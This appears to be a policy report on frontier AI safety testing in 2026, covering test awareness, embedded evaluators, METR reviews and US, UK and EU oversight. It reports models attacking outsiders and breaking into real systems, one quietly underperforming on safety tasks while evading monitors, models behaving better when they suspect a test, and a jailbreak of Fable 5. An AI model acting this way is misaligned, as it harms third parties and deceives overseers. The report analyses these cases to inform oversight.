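A test predicts behaviour in ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two ways this can fail, which bias the results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it believes nobody can get hurt, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. A model that realises someone is checking its conduct may behave better than it otherwise would, which would make it look safer than it is.

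GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of the first problem. In 89 per cent of its runs, its reasoning included a correct statement that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10 per cent for the other models. This makes GPT-6 Astra's high attack rate hard to interpret, although the attacks broke the rules of its task whether or not the targets were real.

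The second problem makes the good results of Anthropic's newer models harder to interpret. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct in only 2 per cent of runs, and identified the test's purpose 45 per cent of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. Its successors recognised such tests far more often and attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better training. Anthropic and AISI disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

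In a separate assessment, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 80 per cent of simulated runs with Mythos 5 and about 30 per cent with Mythos 5.1, Ticong reports. AISI's figures for the same models were 60 and 0.3 per cent. The scenarios and definitions differed, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Both assessments found an improvement, but anyone who had seen only AISI's result might have thought the problem was almost solved.

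Tests of ability can also mislead if a model holds back. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that GPT-6 Astra had quietly underperformed on some safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it.

Evaluators can partly address a model's suspicion that it is being tested by searching its reasoning for signs of this, asking it afterwards what it thought the test was for, and trying to make simulations more realistic. The first two methods work only while models reveal their suspicions in their reasoning or answers. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because the model was too often aware of the simulation. It also recommends treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model wrote that nothing was real, since Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while attacking a real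 person.

More realistic tests can also be less safe. The open internet is the most convincing setting, but its use exposed outsiders to risk in July. A sealed simulation protects them but gives the model more chances to notice that something is wrong, so testing before release probably has to be combined with monitoring afterwards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour emerged only after a 24-hour review had cleared it for wider internal use and Anthropic's staff were using it under monitoring.

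### The British argument over compulsion

On 1 September, four weeks after AISI's report on the incident, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations had received it, and that no developer had previously withheld a major model from AISI before launch. Anthropic did not explain the decision, and no evidence links it to AISI's report. AISI later got the model and included it in its October comparison, but that was too late for its findings to change the safeguards before launch.

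Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent safety testing mandatory. Others in Britain have come close to this position. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, said in a speech around the start of December that testing before release should become the norm, which could mean a law or only a custom. The Labour MP Liam Byrne argues that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

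Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a legal duty in a BBC interview on 6 December. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that his main worry was that Britain might legislate and lose access to the frontier models as a result. In his view, a country with rules and no companies to apply them to is no better off than one with every company and no rules. Faisal (2026), in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, adds his reason, which was that the most advanced models come first from the United States and then, after a delay, from China. Officials similarly fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

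The events of 2026 undercut part of this reply. Britain had no testing law when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, or in June, when the American government temporarily cut off foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Avoiding legislation therefore does not secure access for AISI or British customers. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change expects more such restrictions, because the American government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

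A law could still do harm, despite these cases. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release at about the time it missed Mythos 5.1, so Britain has voluntary access to lose. A company facing a British duty could delay its launch in Britain, or stop sharing early versions and provide only what the law required. How likely this is depends on how much the British market is worth to the company and how heavy the duty is, and Reynolds estimated neither. The European Union, which has legal powers to demand access, has had mixed results so far. Its cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but did not get Mythos 5.1.

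Reynolds has a stronger argument about the reach of a British law. Byrne's approach would attach the duty to sales in Britain, which gives Parliament leverage only over products that companies want to sell there. Mythos 5.1 was available at first only to selected American organisations, so a condition on British sales would not have applied to it, and AISI would still have had to ask for access. The claim that there is no one to regulate is overstated, though, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Parliament could make testing compulsory for models on sale to the British public, though this might delay their launch. Access to the restricted models that most worry the security services would still depend on American companies and the American government.

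## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AISI can test only the models that companies agree to send it. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting private evaluators work inside the companies, an arrangement called embedded evaluation. These evaluators can follow a model through training, see how staff use it and question the people who make decisions about it.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing outside evaluators within AI companies. Testing a finished model comes too late for some dangers, because a model could corrupt its successor or run copies of itself without permission while only the company is using it. Much of the risk also depends on the company, for example on whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs. A model may also recognise that a final test is a test. Apollo cites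 a recent incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, where the behaviour behind the incident arose too early in development for a test of the final version to have caught it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. The two companies have kept these promises to different degrees.

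### The terms at each company

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, close to what the company's own risk assessors have. The team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and weaker rights to publish. Anthropic acknowledges that it approves newer evaluators' reports, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026).

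OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against their developers. It will check four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that no model has tried it during internal use, and that a model's reasoning would give it away.
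- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. In this kind of training a model tries tasks and learns from the scores it receives.
- Transluce will judge the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", which means getting a good score without doing the task properly.
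- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems.

Goodfire's work is the hardest to call oversight. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work for OpenAI, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. The table compares the three arrangements with the clearest terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
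|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, by Anthropic's commitment | Four months, with six staff | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools and systems, much as Anthropic's risk assessors have | At first, selected models, unfinished versions, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, at least one of them unreleased; selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
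| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | Editorial control, but no results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove sensitive information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |

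OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. All three evaluators may tell readers when a redaction affected their conclusions. Apollo can also say when OpenAI has declined to attest to something an employee said. Transluce promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard.

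The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging of these limits. The main reason to put evaluators inside a company is to examine models before the public can use them, and Transluce will have to leave those results out of what it publishes. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, so a serious finding would at least reach people with authority over the company. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, which supports Mowshowitz's complaint that the pilots fall short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz still welcomes the pilots and thinks well of the evaluators OpenAI chose.

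The companies had wanted more control than they ended up with, at least on paper. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, even though Amodei had said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, which might discourage staff from speaking frankly. They also discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would make evaluators harder to find because so few people can do this work. The companies' fear has some basis. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models in the first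 and probed METR's systems in the second, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Who pays, and how the arrangements end

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment it published in November, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It can afford to do so because donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI either, although OpenAI covers its computing costs.

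Accenture's arrangement is different. Anthropic pays the firm, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A month later Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the contract, but its evaluation unit might still feel dependent on it.

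The OpenAI pilots end automatically. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled its details, so Transluce will write its first report while still negotiating the second assessment. If they disagree over access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. METR's position at Anthropic has no comparable end date, but it depends on Anthropic's continued consent.

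### METR's October review of misalignment risk

METR's recent work at Anthropic includes two reviews of the company's August 2026 risk report, a 186-page document covering the models Anthropic had between February and July. The first review dealt with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". METR asked whether the evidence supported the new rating.

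Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case in eight claims, the most important of which form three lines of defence. The first is that the models are unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly. The second is that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive harmful tendencies that Anthropic has missed. The third is that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model tried to cause one, although Anthropic was less sure of this for a model with pervasive hidden aims.

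METR's reviewers did not have employee-like access. They explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) that they began before Anthropic announced the new terms and worked only from the internal version of the report. They call the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

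Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

These two judgements are compatible. If a model lacks the skill to carry out a catastrophic plan unnoticed, it matters less whether the model would want to or whether monitoring would catch it. But this protection is the first to weaken, because each new model is more capable. Once models have that skill, a company needs good evidence about their aims and its own safeguards, and METR found that evidence inadequate. The verdict therefore gives little assurance about models built after July.

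METR had reached a similarly mixed judgment in the spring, when it reviewed the February report's section on automated research. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based only on the evidence Anthropic presented. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research in important fields. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

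The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published one, and these led the October reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In March a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had done the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Developers will have to rely more on monitoring as models improve, so an overly favourable public account of it is a serious fault.

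### METR's November assessment of research speed

METR's second project looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for oversight because faster progress leaves less time to review each model, and because a company whose AI systems do much of its research could gain dangerous capabilities before outsiders notice.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, starting two months before the company announced their access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or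 unreleased models. That access is closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-3 on the scale of assurance levels.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR used an index that combines results from many tests into one score. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

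Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It was more confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. These estimates do not show that Anthropic has become twice as fast at open-ended work that is hard to score.

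METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

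Anthropic's reason for the redactions is respectable, since publishing details of how to speed up AI research could worsen the problem METR was studying. But readers lose more from these redactions than from those in METR's study of four companies earlier in the year, which METR said had mostly not mattered to its conclusions. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Another expert might well reach a different conclusion from that evidence, but the redactions prevent them from trying. They also show how much a company can withhold through "narrow" redactions when the most useful evidence is also commercially valuable.

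Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had warned about this six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies do not yet make standard safety claims that anyone can confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Developing those methods requires many researchers to argue over the same evidence, and an evaluator who reports only a judgement gives others little to build on, even if it is right.

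### The public and private versions of one sentence

Anthropic's estimate of how much AI has sped up its research is the clearest example of what an outsider with access can add. In the published version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up this work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Newspapers and financial sites could only repeat the claim, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) did.

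METR could compare the public version with the private one. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private report's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

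The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not a lie, but it left out the company's doubt. That doubt mattered because Anthropic's own safety rules include an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A reader of the public report would have had little reason to suspect that they had.

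Preparing for outside review can also lead a company to find problems itself. Anthropic discovered the fourth of its models' break-ins to real systems only because, while assembling transcripts for METR, it noticed a set that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic likens METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Both work among employees, read internal records and judge whether the institution follows sound practice. But a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and their regulator can order it to change, whereas Anthropic chose METR, which cannot order it to do anything.

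In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a harsh critique written in September before Anthropic had announced its terms, Gyges (2026) argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and too little independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify some of these staff, and says the whole proposal looks suspiciously like an attempt to avoid real oversight.

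The reviews METR has published since then count against the charge that it exists to flatter Anthropic. METR called the company's risk report far from adequate and told the public that the company's acceleration was closer to two than Anthropic had indicated. Social ties may still have softened its judgements in ways outsiders can't see, especially where the evidence is hidden. The complaint about staffing also holds up fairly well, because six people, though more than METR used for its November assessment, have to monitor a company that produces hundreds of millions of transcripts.

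Anthropic's power to end the arrangement is a more serious concern. Expelling METR after such a public commitment would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection. But a company can also make an evaluator less effective without expelling it, by answering slowly, refusing particular requests or redacting more. Transluce's promise to publish refusals is a sensible defence against this that other evaluators could copy.

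In all the 2026 reviews of Anthropic described here, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, so Anthropic could accept its criticism and carry on. METR has not yet had to report, shortly before a launch, that a valuable model was too dangerous to use. Such a finding would put much more strain on both sides. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised to stop work if an evaluator says it should.

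Embedded evaluators can tell the public more than bank examiners can, because examiners' reports on individual American banks are normally confidential. METR can publish its conclusions and say when missing evidence affected them. It cannot act on what it finds, whereas a bank regulator can, usually without telling the public why. Legislators could combine the two approaches by giving evaluators both a right of entry and a right to publish. California already plans to require embedded verifiers.

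## Voluntary federal testing in the United States and the order against Fable 5

The US government also tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. But in June 2026, it used its power over exports to make Anthropic withdraw a model already on sale.

### CAISI's work, authority and budget

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. It tests models before and after release and does joint research with developers. According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced models not yet available to the public.

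Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI, but it has little authority because it relies on agreements that developers can leave. Anthropic and OpenAI made their agreements in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the government had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and President Trump's AI action plan. A later administration could presumably rewrite all five.

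CAISI's budget was about $15 million in mid-2026, roughly a sixth of what AISI receives. The whole budget would pay for at most 15 moderate (AAL-2) audits at the price Brundage and colleagues estimate. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues for mandatory vetting and considers CAISI's budget too small to assess models systematically. He wants Congress to give CAISI a basis in law and at least $100 million a year. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to Trump, has called for the same sum.

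### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump began his second term by revoking his predecessor's order requiring AI companies to run safety tests and share the results. By spring 2026 he was planning his own order, and several companies expected to send executives to the signing on 21 May. He cancelled the event because he disliked the text, telling reporters that he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). On 2 June he signed a revised version without ceremony. The revision cut the review period from 90 days to 30 (Semafor, *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026).

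The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up two things. The first was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which are "covered frontier models". The second was a voluntary framework under which developers can:

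- ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners;
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, with no minimum. They come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. A developer can ask about an unfinished model, but the order does not establish any review of training plans or of a company's internal use of its models.

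The order also covers a narrow range of dangers. The NSA's threshold is based on hacking skill, so a model could fall below it and still be good at designing pathogens. The test measures ability rather than conduct, so it would miss a tendency to attack outsiders like the one AISI found in Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The order does not mention CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, lead the work, and the Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. The government chose an intelligence agency to decide which models to examine, although CAISI had more experience testing them with developers.

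Trump included a clause stating that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or "preclearance" for new models. But a separate clause leaves federal departments' existing legal powers unchanged, and the government used one of those powers ten days later.

### An unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, reviewed it in a closed meeting at the White House. Gao (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that participants were still discussing whether they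 needed another meeting to settle details, so the text may not have been as final as the White House suggested.

According to two people at the meeting, Trump's advisers said the government would not for now test open-weight models, which anyone can download. This is a large gap, because nobody can recall such a model after release.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories of their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), range from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right to Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. They accept that the government may have to keep some parts secret. But they argue that it has a duty to disclose the standards, requirements and structure of a process that could let it deny the public access to a model, and that Congress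 needs the same information to write a law. They also object that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview.

The request is reasonable. There are good reasons to keep test questions and detailed results secret, but those reasons do not apply to the timetable, the name of the official who decides or the consequences of a bad result.

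CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework a day after the letter. The White House does not appear to have published it by early December either.

### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed his order. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

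In the weeks before Fable 5 launched, the US government, AISI, private evaluators and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past its safeguards in voluntary tests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

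Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower jailbreak. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. News of this reached officials who, Sexton writes, had taken no part in the earlier evaluations.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the government. It immediately barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

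Anthropic objected publicly the same day. It said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read particular code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

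Over the next two weeks Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on a fix. It trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again to customers worldwide the next day.

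The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists commitments the company made to the government, without identifying which, if any, were conditions for lifting the controls. Anthropic will give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will also report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide computing power for government testing, and work towards a shared voluntary industry standard.

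### What each side explained

Nearly everything the public knows about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making it look minor. Its account did become more complete when its second statement disclosed the exploit code. The first had mentioned only that the model found minor, previously known vulnerabilities.

Anthropic reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that all eight other models it tested, including its own older Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic added that researchers at CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

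The design of the safeguards makes this plausible. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that dangerous ones would be less likely to get through. Someone could therefore get past the filters and obtain only routine help with security work. Officials who saw that a safeguard had failed would also have needed to ask what it had let through.

There was no agreed way to answer that question. Anthropic and several other companies, including Amazon, have since begun drafting one. Anthropic's proposal would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first. It might score higher on ease of use, if it took little more than a request to fix some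 code.

The government explained much less. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although Trump had disclaimed any system of preclearance four weeks earlier. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department, particularly about access by foreigners. Fable 5 went back to users around the world, so the government evidently no longer thought it necessary to keep foreigners out. It did not explain why a ban based on nationality made sense as a response to a jailbreak that Americans could use just as well.

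Sexton also asks whether the government would have issued the same order over a reported jailbreak in GPT-5.5, which he considers similar in ability to Fable 5. Anthropic had already fallen out with the Department of War, and Sexton wonders whether the administration was predisposed to punish the company. No public evidence settles this. The government may have had classified reasons for its decision, but outsiders cannot judge whether those reasons were good.

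That month, OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers after the government asked it to, and Gao reports that officials approved access case by case. This makes it less likely that the administration was targeting Anthropic alone. It also suggests that a request can be enough to limit a release, at least when a company has just seen a competitor lose its main product.

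Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the White House had in effect built a system of "soft compliance". She thinks companies can't really refuse to cooperate once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. AISI can't back its requests with a comparable threat, which may help explain why it did not get Mythos 5.1 before launch when American testing bodies reportedly did.

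### The argument over a statute

Supporters of a testing law think the Fable 5 case answers the objection that such a law would give the government a veto over new models. "That is already the status quo," Sexton writes. In his view, decisions now depend on officials' relationships with companies, and a law would create a predictable process that treats developers equally. While its model was still offline, Anthropic similarly said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask what standards it used to evaluate models and on what basis it had restricted Anthropic. They also wanted Congress to create a public federal framework.

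Opponents argue instead that if officials can withdraw a product used by millions without giving reasons, Congress should hesitate to give them permanent power over every release. Sexton concedes much of this, writing that giving CAISI authority over releases would create potential for White House interference like the Fable 5 directive, and that this or a later administration could weaponise the power for reasons unrelated to safety. He also worries about speed, because developers release new models every few months while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to decide.

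The case proves the supporters' first point, that the government already has a veto, since it used one on a model that had gone through weeks of voluntary testing. The case does not show that a statute would restrain that veto. A new testing law would leave export-control powers in place unless Congress also limited them, so officials who disliked a test result could still bypass the new procedure. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would add to the commerce secretary's powers by allowing emergency orders against a model.

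A law would better answer opponents if it required officials to publish their reasons, compare a suspect model with others already on sale, and let the developer appeal quickly. Under such rules, the government would have had to address Anthropic's comparisons within days. It could still have suspended Fable 5 before examining the evidence, as any workable emergency power would allow.

The largest companies disagree about what Congress should do. OpenAI wants a single national standard that overrides state laws. Anthropic wants mandatory testing and would keep the state laws unless Congress passes something at least as strong. Google has proposed an industry-backed body under federal supervision to verify voluntary audits.

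### The autumn of 2026

Trump chose another voluntary arrangement. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". The companies endorsed "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formalising industry self-regulation, though the accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Dario Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

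Trump also signed an executive order that day directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order gives CAISI no new powers and does not change the June framework.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections, which may matter more. When they take control in January 2027, their committee chairs will be able to subpoena the unpublished framework and the records of the Fable 5 decision, which the five senators could only request by letter. Passing a testing law will be harder, because it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

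## Review required by law in the European Union and China

The European Union and China legally require developers to submit to review, which Britain and the American federal government have so far not done. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess severe risks and lets officials inspect their models. China requires companies to pass a test, mostly of what their model will say, before they release a chatbot to the public.

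### What a provider owes the EU

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training uses more than 10^25 operations. A provider is a company that develops a model and offers it on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must first notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies usually learn this early because they reserve computing power well before training, according to *Recital 112*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. If a model needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations over eight weeks, its developer knows from the plan that it will cross the threshold, so the two weeks start before training does. A developer that had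 made no estimate would cross the threshold on the fifth day of training and would have to notify the Commission before the end of the third week.

The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when nobody has notified it, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It must publish a list of the models with systemic risk.

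*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would; assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft. The article does not specify who should do the testing.

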